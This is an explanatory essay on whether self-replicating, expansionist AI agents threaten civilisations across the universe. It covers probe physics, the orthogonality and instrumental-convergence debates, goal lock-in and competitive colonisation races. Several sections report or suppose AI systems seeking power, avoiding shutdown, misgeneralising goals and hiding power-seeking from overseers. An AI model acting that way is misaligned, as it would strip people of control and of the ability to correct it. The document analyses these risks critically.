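# Expansionist AI agents as a cosmic-scale threat, and whether civilisations must coordinate against them

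## Self-replicating probes and the origin of the worry

An expansionist agent is an agent, in most discussions an artificial intelligence (AI), that seeks control of as much matter and energy as it can reach. Some writers argue that one such agent, built anywhere, would endanger every civilisation within its range. In their argument, an agent arises that seeks resources without limit. It puts whatever it gains into further growth, so it spreads faster than agents that use their resources for other things. When it reaches matter that others hold, it takes or ruins it. A civilisation cannot protect itself by keeping to its own territory, and it cannot be everywhere at once to stop the agent, so civilisations have to act together. The conclusion depends on all of these steps, and people dispute each of them.

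### The reachable universe

Physics limits how far an expansionist agent could spread. Nothing travels faster than light, and the universe is expanding at an accelerating rate, so beyond a certain distance the gap between two galaxies grows too fast for even light to cross. Astronomers call this boundary the event horizon. The *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) puts it at a redshift of about 1.8, which means that light from galaxies there has stretched to 2.8 times its original wavelength by the time it reaches Earth. Most of the galaxies in the Hubble Deep Field, a long-exposure photograph of a small patch of sky, are already beyond it. Telescopes show them as they once were, but nothing that leaves Earth today will ever reach them. Heyl pointed out in *The Long-Term Future of Space Travel* that the horizon limits where people can go as well as what they can see.

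The reachable universe is the region that a traveller leaving now, below light speed, could ever reach. In *Capturing the cosmos*, the physicist Jay Olson puts its farthest galaxy about 16 billion light-years away for a craft moving at nearly the speed of light. A sphere of expansion that started today would reach galaxies at a growing rate for about 19 billion years, then at a falling rate until it could reach no more. Messages sent from seven out of eight of the galaxies it reached could never get back to the Milky Way, so nobody here would learn if something went wrong there.

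Within that limit, the usual measure of a civilisation's size is the scale that the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed in 1964, which ranks civilisations by the power they use. Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, gives it as

$$K = \tfrac{1}{10}\log_{10} W - 0.6$$

where $W$ is power in watts. Humanity uses about 20 trillion watts and scores 0.73. Each whole step up the scale is a factor of ten billion. Type II, at $10^{26}$ watts, is roughly the output of a star like the Sun; type III, at $10^{36}$, is the scale of a galaxy, and a civilisation there counts as galaxy-spanning.

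### How a self-replicating probe works

A self-replicating probe, or von Neumann probe, is a spacecraft that builds copies of itself from material it finds. The copies travel on and do the same, so the sender has to build only the first probe.

The mathematician Martin Barlow (2012), in *Galactic exploration by directed self-replicating probes*, worked out a fairly sober version. His probe is a collection of machines and nothing like a bacterium. Robots explore the new star system and gather metals and ices. A slow assembler refines these into components. The components make up a factory, and the factory turns out new robots and new assemblers. Only the robots and the assembler have to make the journey. Barlow assumes a speed of one per cent of light speed, hops of up to 100 light-years, and 1,000 years between arrival and the next launch. If $h$ is the length of a hop, $v$ the speed of the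 probe and $T$ the time it takes to reproduce, the frontier advances at

$$v_e = \frac{h}{T + h/v}$$

By Barlow's numbers, a probe takes 10,000 years to travel from one star to the next and only 1,000 to build copies of itself, so the frontier moves at ten elevenths of the probes' speed and crosses the galaxy in about ten million years. The galaxy is about a thousand times older than that. The AI in such a probe must be very good at narrow jobs, such as judging what an asteroid contains, but Barlow does not think it needs human-level initiative.

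Carl Sagan and William Newman raised the fear in 1983 that copying errors might turn a harmless probe into one that never stops replicating. Barlow replies that his scheme takes about 1,000 generations and some $4 \times 10^{11}$ factories, far fewer than the $10^{16}$ cell divisions in a human lifetime. Errors in those divisions do cause cancer, so the comparison is less reassuring than it looks. But the probes make about 25,000 times fewer copies, and designers can add safeguards, such as a built-in limit on the number of generations.

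Olson (2014), in *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations*, extended the picture to the whole universe. In his model, expanding civilisations appear at random points, and each grows as a sphere until it runs into another, like bubbles in boiling water. Olson assumes both self-reproducing craft and sustained travel at a large fraction of light speed, and concedes that the model would need major changes if either proved impossible.

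### Eternity in six hours

*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013), written at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, is the best-known attempt to show that travel on this scale is possible. Armstrong and Sandberg wanted to sharpen the Fermi paradox, the tension between the apparent likelihood of alien life and the lack of any sign of it. If humans could launch probes at every reachable galaxy with modest effort, so could other civilisations, and the lack of any sign of them would need explaining for millions of galaxies instead of only our own.

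"Eternity in Six Hours" estimates that the replicator, the part of the probe that has to arrive in working order, would weigh 30 grams, including its AI and manipulator arms. The estimate is based partly on the acorn, a one-gram solar-powered machine that builds a very large structure. The upper bound is 500 tonnes, from a design that the engineer Robert Freitas published in 1980.

The launcher stays at home, so a probe carries fuel only for braking. The relativistic rocket equation gives the amount:

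$$\Delta v = c \tanh\left(\frac{I_{sp}}{c}\,\ln\frac{m_0}{m_1}\right)$$

Here $\Delta v$ is the speed to shed, $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the masses before and after braking, and $I_{sp}$ measures how much push the engine gets from a given amount of fuel. The masses appear inside a logarithm, so modest increases in speed require enormous amounts of extra fuel. A fission rocket must start with 31 tonnes to stop 30 grams from half the speed of light, and with 32 million tonnes to stop it from 80 per cent of light speed.

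A Dyson swarm, a cloud of collectors around the Sun that catches most of its light, powers the launch. To build it, machines lay out one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury and use the power to mine the planet and throw the material into orbit. The material is made into mirrors and collectors, which beam back power for more mining. If each batch takes five years to process, dismantling Mercury takes 31 years, with most of the material removed in the last four. Electromagnetic guns then fire the probes straight at their target galaxies, with no refuelling stops. Each galaxy gets two probes at the lower speeds and 40 at the highest, to allow for collisions with dust.

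| Braking method | Speed (share of light speed) | Launch mass | Reach (billion light-years) | Galaxies | Launch time, 30 g replicator | Launch time, 500 t replicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission rocket | 50% | 35 t | 4.0 | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion rocket | 80% | 15 t | 7.6 | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter rocket | 99% | 5 kg | 13.3 | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |
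| None | 99% | 1 kg | 13.3 | 4.1 billion | 24 minutes | 754 years |

The launch times assume that the swarm's whole output goes into the project. The title refers to the fusion case, in which launching 1.5 billion probes takes six hours of the Sun's energy output. The probes without rockets suit only the most distant targets, because a coasting craft loses speed relative to the galaxies around it as space expands. Because of the same loss, a probe launched at 99 per cent of light speed can reach 13 billion light-years and not Olson's 16. Even the longest reach covers only about 2.4 per cent of the bright galaxies in the observable universe. On arrival, each replicator builds its own swarm and sends probes to the stars of its new galaxy, so two or three generations would reach nearly every star.

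The cosmology here is standard, but the engineering is conjecture, as Armstrong and Sandberg acknowledge. They ask what known physics allows, and assume that people will eventually copy anything nature does and automate any task they can perform. Nobody has built a machine that replicates itself from raw rock, let alone one that weighs 30 grams and still works after billions of years in flight. *Artificial Intelligence Probes for Interstellar Exploration and Colonization* (Hein, 2016) extrapolates from existing hardware and estimates that, with technology of around 2050, a probe whose computer matches a human brain would weigh about 260 tonnes, nearly nine million times as much. The argument still holds, because even with the 500-tonne replicator the launches would take thousands of years, which is very little on a cosmic timescale.

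Dust is a more serious problem. Armstrong and Sandberg name it, along with rocket efficiency, as the most vulnerable part of the design. The number of probes needed for one to arrive is

$$R = e^{dA\rho}$$

where $d$ is the distance, $A$ the cross-section of the probe and $\rho$ the density of grains large enough to destroy it. If $\rho$ were ten times higher, the thirty or so probes per galaxy at the far edge would become several hundred trillion. They also set $A$ at one square centimetre, on the assumption that a probe can fold up that tightly while it coasts. For a probe of a few kilograms this is just about imaginable. But the figure of two fusion probes per galaxy holds only for a body about as thin, and 15 tonnes at the density of water would then form a rod 150 kilometres long. On the same dust model an unshielded fusion probe one square metre in cross-section would have practically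 no chance of reaching the farthest galaxies. Shields flying ahead of the probe might solve this; the paper mentions them but leaves them out of the calculation. The spread of probes through a single galaxy, at Barlow's speeds, needs far less to go right than the launch at a billion galaxies does.

### Intelligence and goals

Feasible probes become a threat only if someone or something wants to fill the universe with them. Most recent writers have in mind a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best human minds in practically every field. The standard explanation for why so capable a mind might pursue something so pointless is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the orthogonality thesis in 2012: almost any level of intelligence can go together with almost any final goal. Intelligence here means skill at finding means to ends. It lets an agent predict what each action will lead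 to, but those predictions don't determine which outcome the agent prefers.

In a July 2025 talk titled *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith illustrates the point with a utilitarian and an AI that wants only paperclips. The two gather resources in the same way and differ only in what they make with them. In his 2024 essay series on otherness and control, Carlsmith used the term "deep atheism" for a fundamental mistrust of nature and of "bare intelligence" as sources of good, with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky as his main example.

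Some moral realists disagree, holding that there are moral facts and that a sufficiently clear thinker would discover them and act on them. This would make a superintelligence safe only if moral facts exist and knowing them motivates any agent to act on them. The second condition seems less plausible than the first, since people often know what is right and do something else. Still, the orthogonality thesis is only a claim about what is possible. It removes one reason to expect a superintelligence to be safe, but doesn't establish how likely anyone is to build a mind with a boundless goal.

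Olson's 2014 paper lists an AI accident among the possible causes of expansion. Someone switches on a self-improving system with a crude goal such as "maximize performance", and it finds no reason to stop at the edge of its planet or its galaxy. In *Capturing the cosmos*, Olson thinks this unlikely, because an instruction to stay within a small region of space should be much easier to get right than an instruction to make everyone happy. The instruction probably is easier to write, but a trained system might not adopt it as its own goal. Olson instead expects small, secretive groups of human zealots to launch the probes, so an expansionist agent could also be created deliberately.

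### From von Neumann to the "locusts"

The idea of a machine that copies itself goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann. In the 1940s he designed a "universal constructor" within a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change state by fixed rules. Arthur Burks completed the work and published it in 1966, after von Neumann's death. By then such machines had already appeared in fiction as a threat. In 1963 Fred Saberhagen began his stories about the Berserkers, self-replicating war machines left over from a conflict between two alien races. They roam the galaxy and try to destroy all life.

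In 1980, Freitas and the physicist Frank Tipler turned self-replicating probes into a serious proposal for exploration. Three years later, the astronomer David Brin's paper "The Great Silence" brought Saberhagen's theme into the scientific debate as one explanation of why nobody has heard from other civilisations. Unlike most of the alternatives, deadly probes would explain the silence even if they had been launched only once, anywhere in the galaxy. But Armstrong and Sandberg think their own results count against the idea. If probes take so few resources that their makers can station them everywhere, very few young civilisations would escape notice, which makes humanity's survival hard to explain.

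Berserkers kill because their makers built them to. In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson argued that competition alone, without malice, could push colonists into a wasteful race for new territory. The recent debate owes more to him than to Saberhagen. Carlsmith uses the word "locusts" for value systems devoted only to growth and to consuming resources as fast as possible; an agent with such values is also called a pure expander. The older fear persists too. Ellery argues that civilisations that know nothing of each other's behaviour face a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, and that a single such encounter pushes both towards a Berserker strategy. He also sees superintelligence as a possible competitor with humanity for physical resources.

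Nobody has ever observed an expansionist agent of this kind, a self-replicating probe or any civilisation other than our own. Astronomers have searched data from two infrared satellites, IRAS and ISO, for the waste heat of Dyson spheres, and Ellery reports that they found none, either around single stars or across whole galaxies. No one has seen the cluster of engineered galaxies that Olson says would reveal a distant expansion in progress. *Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos* (2020) describes simulations that randomly sampled the Drake equation, which multiplies together the factors that determine how many civilisations exist. AI came to characterise the Milky Way in most of the runs, but simulations cannot replace observations, because several of those factors, including the share of suitable planets on which life begins, are still guesses.

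## Which goals make an agent expand without limit

Nobody has an expansionist agent to study, so predictions about one have to start from the goals it might have. Most goals would give an agent some use for another galaxy, but far fewer would make it risk everything to get one, or leave it dissatisfied while anyone else held any matter.

### One galaxy for certain, or a chance of a hundred

Goals are satiable when a modest share of resources mostly fulfils them. Human goals seem satiable, as Bostrom (2024) argues in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, because we would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1 per cent chance of 100.

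Suppose that an agent maximises expected utility, which means that it multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability, adds up the results and picks the option with the highest total. Suppose also that losing the gamble leaves it with nothing, and let $p$ be the probability of winning 100 galaxies. An agent with linear goals, for which each galaxy is worth as much as the one before, compares $100p$ with 1 and gambles whenever $p$ is above 1 per cent. Now take an agent that values $x$ galaxies at $x/(x+1)$. One galaxy is worth 1/2 to it and 100 galaxies are worth 100/101, so it gambles only if

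$$p \cdot \frac{100}{101} > \frac{1}{2}$$

which requires $p$ to be above 50.5 per cent. To this agent, the 99 extra galaxies together are worth slightly less than the one it can have for certain. The formula is only an illustration, but any curve that flattens in this way makes an agent demand better odds than a linear agent would.

A satiable agent may still expand. Under this formula every new galaxy adds some value, so the agent would take any it could get without giving anything up. Even an agent whose goal has a firm limit, such as keeping one planet comfortable, could want spare territory in case of accidents. Satiability mainly affects how much the agent would risk, or how hard it would fight, to gain more. Bostrom suggests that developers might find it easier to give a superintelligence a highly satiable goal than to align it fully with what humans want.

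| What the agent wants | Does it expand? | Does it gamble? | Would a share satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satiable: a modest amount of resources is nearly enough | Yes, if expansion is cheap and safe | Only at good odds | Mostly |
| Linear: every galaxy counts the same | As far as it can | Whenever it gains on average | Only if fighting for more would gain less on average |
| Pure expander: growth and consumption for their own sake | As far and as fast as it can | Probably, for the sake of more growth | No |
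| Local or self-regarding: its own region or its own condition | Only to protect itself | Rarely | Yes, if it feels safe |
| Impatient: results soon | Hardly at all over cosmic distances | For quick gains | Yes, if the share comes quickly |
| Destructive or sadistic: ruin or suffering | Wherever it expects to find targets | Depends on whether more harm always counts for more | Not a destroyer; possibly a sadist |

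An AI that wants to calculate as many digits of π as possible can always use more computers, so its goal is close to linear in resources. It also has a reason to hurry, because galaxies keep passing beyond the cosmic event horizon and out of reach. Olson points out that anyone who wants to coordinate matter on the largest scale gains by moving early.

Agents that care only about themselves have less use for distant galaxies. Bostrom gives the example of AIs that each have the preference "I want high reward". Each cares only about its own reward, so their goals differ even though the wording is the same. Such an AI might need only one well-guarded machine. But if it sees every other power as a possible threat, it might want a very wide margin of safety around that machine.

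An impatient agent has much less reason to accumulate resources. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines a superintelligence whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible; hoarding resources would only delay the delivery. Over cosmic distances, even mild impatience weakens the motive to expand. If an agent values each year's results 1 per cent less than the previous year's, a star system that it reaches after 10,000 years, the length of one hop in Barlow's scheme, is worth about $10^{-44}$ of what it would be worth today. An impatient agent can still do great harm nearby. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's example of an AI that aims to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives everyone alive tumours so that it can run medical trials.

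Agents that aim to destroy others, such as Saberhagen's Berserkers, expand because their targets are elsewhere. No share of the universe would satisfy them, because they object to others keeping any of it. A sadistic agent could create its victims at home, so how far it expands depends on whether it always wants more of them.

Real agents would probably have several goals at once, and on a cosmic scale a goal with no upper limit on its value tends to outweigh the others. Thorstad uses the term "rapid swamping" for cases where an agent could gain so much from one goal, by its own standards, that the gain outweighs its concern about disempowering humanity. Suppose an AI puts a value of 1 on leaving other civilisations alone and a value of one billionth on each galaxy it controls. With a single galaxy at stake, it would leave them alone. But the fastest probes Armstrong and Sandberg consider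 could reach 4.1 billion galaxies, which together are worth 4.1 to the AI, so it would expand at other civilisations' expense. Thorstad replies that nobody has given good reasons to expect developers to build an agent whose values are so badly wrong. Even so, the example shows that good behaviour on Earth would be weak evidence of good behaviour when a universe is at stake.

### Why so many goals make resources useful

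A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants as a means. The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro in 2008 and Bostrom in 2012 argued that agents with very different final goals would share many instrumental ones, an idea philosophers call the instrumental convergence thesis. An agent can do little for its goal if somebody switches it off or gives it a different one, and more resources, more information and better thinking help with nearly any goal. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, notes that most of these instrumental goals amount to forms of power.

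The mathematical version that philosophers discuss most comes from Alexander Turner and colleagues, who published it in 2021. Their agent moves between a finite number of states, such as rooms in a building, and collects a reward in each. They define the power that an agent has in state $s$ as

$$\text{Power}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

Here $R(s)$ is the reward in the current state, and $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the total reward the agent collects from that state onwards if it chooses optimally. The number $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the reward functions the agent might have, and the fraction in front stops the total from growing without bound as $\gamma$ approaches 1. A state therefore gives an agent power if the agent can do well from there on average across its possible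 goals.

Turner and colleagues then shuffle the rewards among the states and count the results. If one state offers every path that a second state does, and more, it is more powerful than the second in at least as many shuffles as it is less powerful. Agents tend to do best by moving towards states that offer more paths. Shutdown leads only back to itself, so it offers the fewest. Suppose a far-sighted agent can settle permanently in any of ten states, each with a different reward, and one of them is shutdown. Shutdown is its best choice in only a tenth of the shuffles.

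This result is about options, so it does not directly address the worry about expansion, which concerns resources. To connect the two, Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that when $\gamma$ is close to 1, the best strategies tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of any other agents around.

### Objections and replies

Whether an agent pursues something useful also depends on what it would have to give up. A billion dollars would help Gallow with many of his goals, but he doesn't plan to become a billionaire, because he values the time it would take more than the money and would probably fail anyway. He therefore asks what a rational agent would choose if its desires were chosen at random. He finds that it would tend to favour acts that leave less to chance, acts that keep its desires as they are, and acts that give it more choices later, but he finds no general bias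 towards acquiring resources.

One of Gallow's examples shows the bias towards keeping later choices open. Each day an agent sees a new prize, and it can either take the prize, which ends the game, or wait. If there are ten prizes and the agent is equally likely to prefer any of them, it waits on the first day nine times out of ten. An agent that controls more matter can probably do more things later, so this result gives some support to the expectation that agents will expand. But Gallow warns against reading too much into such biases, because a favoured choice can still be unlikely. People who pick a number between one and a billion favour round numbers, but hardly any would pick exactly 500,000,000.

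Thorstad also objects that showing power would help an agent reach its goals doesn't show that the agent will seek it. It is much harder still to show that the agent will seek so much power that humanity permanently loses control, as the argument for catastrophe requires. Thorstad would find money useful, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people's welfare. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne raise the same possibility, noting that nation states seek power without obliterating all their competitors.

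Thorstad also objects to the counting of shuffles. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, which he calls Dreamland, where the agent counts sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, Turner's theorem favours entering it over every other option. If agents really would go there, the danger has an easy fix. But a clever agent might see that all those states amount to much the same thing, in which case the number of states was never a good guide to what agents do. Shuffling also ignores how agents acquire their values. Someone who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100 could not easily have ended up with the two numbers swapped. Thorstad expects something similar of an AI that has learned from reasonably good training data.

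Other critics question the concepts behind the thesis. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that the thesis depends on an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, such as raising the probability of achieving it, and that the existing accounts are flawed.

Tarsney wrote partly in reply to Gallow and to an earlier version of Thorstad's paper, and he concedes a good deal. In his model, an agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of outcomes, and agents with random goals do tend to choose power in this sense. But many options cannot be ranked by how much power they give. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One option lets an agent rule out any one outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. Another lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 25 per cent. An agent that likes nine of the outcomes would take the first option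 and rule out the tenth. An agent that wants only one would take the second, since 25 per cent is better than the 11 per cent it would get by ruling out another outcome. Predicting which option an agent will choose therefore requires knowing how many of the outcomes it likes.

Tarsney makes an exception for absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome at will. No agent that maximises expected utility could do better than to have it, and near-absolute power is almost as attractive. Such an agent would be tempted to seek it unless its prospects were already very good or the attempt would require too great a sacrifice. But in a world of many strong rivals, seeking power is dangerous and never leads to anything close to absolute power, so the thesis predicts much less.

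On a cosmic scale, this makes neighbours very important. The first agent to expand into an otherwise empty region might come close to absolute power over it, which an agent among equals would not. The critics' objections are also weaker in empty space, because most of them concern an AI that takes control of humanity, and an agent with ordinary scruples could settle an uninhabited galaxy without hurting anybody. Gallow's point about the resources expansion requires matters less too, since one self-replicating probe is enough to start. So expansion into unclaimed territory seems a fairly natural result of linear goals, but the theorems do not show that an agent would take a galaxy where others already live.

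### How a pure expander might arise

These arguments explain why an agent would want resources as a means to some other goal, but not why a pure expander, one of Carlsmith's "locusts", would want them as an end.

Someone might build a pure expander by mistake. The AI in Olson's accident scenario, whose goal is to "maximize performance", would be one if it measured its performance by its size or computing power. The goal of pure expansion is also simple enough for someone to write deliberately.

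Training could lead an AI to value a means as an end. Thorstad describes a 2022 experiment in which Lauro Langosco di Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to open chests with keys. The agent also learned to value collecting keys, and where keys were plentiful it gathered them and ignored the chests. Another agent, which had learned to harvest trees where they were plentiful, cut them down as fast as it could in new surroundings and caused deforestation. An AI rewarded for gathering resources might similarly come to pursue resources for their own sake. Thorstad answers that these were very simple systems, and that a language model trained on nearly all areas of human knowledge is much less likely to make such a mistake. When he suggested the keys-only strategy to OpenAI's GPT-4o, it rejected the idea. This shows that the model understood the game, but it is weaker evidence of what an AI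 would do after long training in an environment that rewards accumulation.

Evidence from language models so far bears mainly on resources as a means. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) reports that further training can make models express a greater desire to acquire resources and avoid changes to their goals. It also reports that models tuned to maximise their reward in a game take the most power-seeking actions, and warns that developers who punish power-seeking may teach a system to do it where they aren't looking. A system could do all of this without valuing resources in themselves. If an agent broke into a computer to finish a task, for example, the task would explain why it wanted access. To show that a system wants resources as an end, researchers would have to see it keep acquiring them when they no longer helped with its task, and preferably when they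 got in the way. The agent that hoarded keys did something like this in a small simulated world, though it wanted keys rather than resources in general. Thorstad (2026) says that no existing example of a goal going wrong in this way is nearly as extreme as the argument for catastrophe requires.

Pure expanders could also evolve. If probes copy themselves with occasional errors, some copies will put slightly more effort into copying than others, and their descendants will become more common. Carlsmith describes a "gradient" towards locust values, in which each small step towards valuing power or growth for its own sake may give an agent a competitive advantage. Over the 1,000 or so generations in Barlow's scheme, a variant that made 1 per cent more copies per generation than its relatives would grow about 20,000-fold relative to them, as long as neither ran out of room.

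### Could an AI keep its goals fixed?

Evolution requires variations that pass from copy to copy, and a digital agent might be able to prevent them. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what human minds can do) would make it possible to preserve a detailed set of goals perfectly. Institutions run by such AIs could then pursue those goals for millions, and plausibly trillions, of years.

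Part of the case rests on digital error correction. A system can store several copies of its goals, compare them regularly and correct any copy that differs from the majority. Suppose each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of developing an error at a given position in the data between two checks. The chance that a majority of copies are wrong at that position is about three in a trillion with three copies, and about one in $10^{17}$ with five. These figures assume that errors strike the copies independently, which is plausible for damage from cosmic rays if the copies are far apart, but false for a design fault that every copy shares. Olson also sees no fundamental barrier to protecting probes against mutation.

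Error correction protects stored information, but an agent's goals also depend on how it interprets that information. An AI that keeps learning and redesigning itself could preserve every word of its original instructions and still come to understand them differently. A commenter in an online debate, *The Control Problem*, similarly objects that error-correcting codes don't carry over from one level of a system's operation to another. The agent could reduce the problem by keeping an unaltered copy of its early self to check how its successors interpret the instructions, but that copy might struggle to judge the plans of a much more capable successor.

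An agent also has to want its goals to stay the same. Gallow's results suggest that it usually would. In his simplest case, an agent that keeps its desires can choose either of two prizes, while an agent that changes them will certainly choose one particular prize. This leaves three possible results, because the agent may care about whether its desires change as well as which prize it gets. If each result is equally likely to be the one it wants most, the agent keeps its desires two times out of three. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals, because an agent that drops a goal no longer has it, and so isn't failing to take the means to a goal it has. Even if this is right, an agent that sees the change coming may still act to prevent it, so the argument gives little reason to expect goals to drift.

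If fixed goals are possible, a careful civilisation could probably keep its own probes from evolving into pure expanders. But error correction would preserve a pure expander's goals equally well, and selection can also act on initial differences between agents. Olson similarly argues that even if most civilisations choose to stay at home, the few that expand will end up controlling nearly all the resources. Among those few, pure expanders could come to dominate without any copying errors, provided that their goals make them faster than everyone else.

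## Whether a wasteful expander outruns a careful one

A pure expander would burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner, but a goal-directed expander wants galaxies for something else, so every galaxy it burns is a loss. If burning galaxies adds enough speed, pure expanders will take most of the universe, and everyone else will have to waste as much as they do or fall behind.

### Hanson's burning commons

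The best-known model of such a race is an economic one, from Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998). In the model, space is nearly empty, with scattered "oases" such as stars. A seed, in effect a self-replicating probe, lands at an oasis and grows into a colony, which later launches its own seeds towards oases farther out. Hanson assumes that nobody can enforce a claim to an oasis before landing there, so whoever arrives first keeps it. He also assumes that technology has stopped improving, that colonies have or can develop different values, and that each colony chooses its own strategy.

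Each colony has to decide how long to stay and what kind of seeds to build. Let $R(s)$ be the resources of a colony that has grown for a time $s$, after it has paid for its launch site. If each seed costs $C$ and only one in $A$ survives the journey, the colony will found on average

$$G = \frac{R(s)}{C\,A}$$

new colonies, as long as the oases ahead are empty. As in Barlow's formula, time spent at each stop slows the advance, so a colony that stays longer grows richer but holds its descendants back. Faster seeds cost more, and longer flights destroy more of them.

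If each colony at the very front can found more than one new colony, some colonists could leave a little earlier or fly a little farther, accept fewer surviving seeds, and pull ahead of the rest. Others could then overtake them in the same way. This stops only when no surplus remains, so at a stable front $G$ equals exactly 1. However many seeds an oasis launches, on average one survives to settle another, because the colony has used all its surplus to go faster.

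A colony can have reason to spend far more resources on each seed to help it survive the journey. If the risk of destruction is the same for every light-year, and one in a trillion plain seeds gets through, then halving that risk would let one in a million through. The colony would therefore be willing to spend up to a million times as many resources on each tougher seed.

Accidents and delays leave some colonists behind the front. They inherit their ancestors' values, so they hurry after it instead of building anything that lasts. Colonists in a hurry ignore resources that are slow to exploit, and Hanson compares them to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the thick trunks mostly untouched. A wave could therefore have crossed our region long ago and missed the Solar System. Hanson's model also predicts traces that astronomers could look for. These include a wall of activity at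 the distant front and, according to his announcement of the paper, many used-up oases and crashed seeds.

Slower colonists with other values might follow the first wave and live on what it left. Hanson notes that if they moved at less than 79 per cent of the first wave's speed, they would reach less than half the volume it did, since volume grows with the cube of distance. He did not model in detail such latecomers, agreements between colonies, or what happens when waves from different origins meet.

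The colonists this process selects want speed, so they have nothing to regret. Racers that wanted the resources for something else do lose by racing. In an invented example, two goal-directed expanders compete for a region of 100 galaxies. If both travel economically, each ends up with 50. If only one burns 30 per cent of the galaxies it captures for speed, it captures 80 and keeps 56, while its rival gets 20. If both burn 30 per cent, each captures 50 and keeps 35. Each expander does better by burning, whatever the other does, because 56 is more than 50 and 35 is more than 20. But if both burn, each ends up with 15 fewer galaxies than if neither had.

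An agreement that both could enforce would save those 30 galaxies. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) argues that our descendants' behaviour depends on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. Selection is a good basis for predicting animal behaviour because animals compete with little coordination on any scale larger than a tribe. Colonists who could make binding agreements across many star systems would be much harder to predict from selection.

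### Copying a rival's strategy

Even without an agreement, a careful expander could try to keep up by doing whatever its rivals do. This idea is called strategy-stealing, after a mathematical proof about games such as noughts and crosses. In these games an extra move never hurts, so the second player cannot have a strategy that always wins. If one existed, the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy, and both players would win, which is impossible.

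In 2019 the AI researcher Paul Christiano applied the idea to competition with AI in *The strategy-stealing assumption*. He credits Jessica Taylor with an argument that if an AI with bad goals controls 1 per cent of the world's resources and humans control the other 99, humans should end up with at least 99 per cent of the universe. They could divide into 99 groups, each as good at gaining influence as the AI, and by symmetry each group should finish with as much as the AI does. The strategy-stealing assumption holds that agents with good values can copy any rival in this way, and so suffer no inherent disadvantage.

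Taylor's argument concerns unit-sum games, in which the players' shares always add up to the same total, but in a race that burns galaxies the total shrinks. Copying the AI's strategy would give the humans 99 per cent of what remained, which might be little. The argument also requires all 99 groups to try as hard as the AI, and people who care mostly about the next few decades might not.

Still, a goal-directed expander's probes could race exactly as a pure expander's do and carry an extra instruction to start on the real goal later. That instruction would hardly slow a probe down, since the probe already needs enough stored knowledge to rebuild an industry from rock. The race also ends eventually, because the expansion of the universe puts distant galaxies out of reach. Once a probe has no reachable galaxies ahead of it, a goal-directed expander has no reason to burn the galaxy the probe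 is in. Half the volume of a sphere lies in the outermost fifth of its radius, so a large share of all reachable galaxies come late in the race, when burning them gains little or nothing.

A pure expander would burn those galaxies too. Carlsmith's 2025 talk centres on this difference, separating races in which all the competitors lose by their own standards from contests in which one side's values give it an advantage. Paperclip makers and utilitarians, like the two expanders with 100 galaxies, would both rather slow down, and Carlsmith is fairly optimistic that advanced technology would help them make credible commitments. A pure expander gains nothing from an agreement to slow down, because it wants to grow and consume quickly. It might accept extra territory in exchange for slowing down, but its rivals would then have to give up some of the resources that the agreement was supposed to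 save.

Carlsmith lists several other ways in which the assumption could fail:

- Agents with moral constraints may refuse to lie, cheat or steal when their rivals don't.
- The most effective strategy may itself involve suffering, exploitation or tyranny, which a good agent counts as a cost. Carlsmith warns that a century in which liberal societies did well is thin evidence that they can beat every possible alternative.
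- Good agents may have to protect vulnerable dependants, such as biological humans.
- Some agents may not mind if their values change over time, so they save the cost of preventing it.
- Some values may be easier to persuade others to adopt.
- Reckless agents may act while careful ones are still thinking, even if the reckless ones would regret it on reflection.

Most of these would matter more in a crowded world than in a race through empty galaxies. Nobody lives there to be cheated or exploited, and vulnerable dependants can stay at home while the probes go ahead. If digital error correction works as well as its advocates expect, keeping values fixed should also take few resources. Recklessness is harder to dismiss, because a rival that launches first from the same place, at the same speed, reaches every galaxy first.

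Carlsmith also admits that the test is somewhat unfair to good values, because he can choose their opponent from every value system imaginable. A bad agent may have scruples or dependants of its own. There is also no single ranking of competitors, since a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land. He concludes that the assumption may well be false and that pure expanders are the most worrying case. He adds that the size of the problem depends on the physics of space colonisation, in which he is not an expert.

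### What a small difference in speed is worth

A simple calculation, which comes from none of these authors, shows how much a speed advantage could matter. In flat space that does not expand, two expanders set out at the same moment from points a distance $d$ apart. The slower one moves at $k$ times the speed of the faster. It gets first to every point whose distance from its own start is less than $k$ times the distance from its rival's. Those points form a ball of radius

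$$r = \frac{k\,d}{1-k^2}$$

which contains the slower expander's starting point and lies mostly on the far side of it from the rival. With $k = 0.99$, the radius is about 50 times $d$. The ball stretches $99d$ away from the rival but only about half of $d$ towards it.

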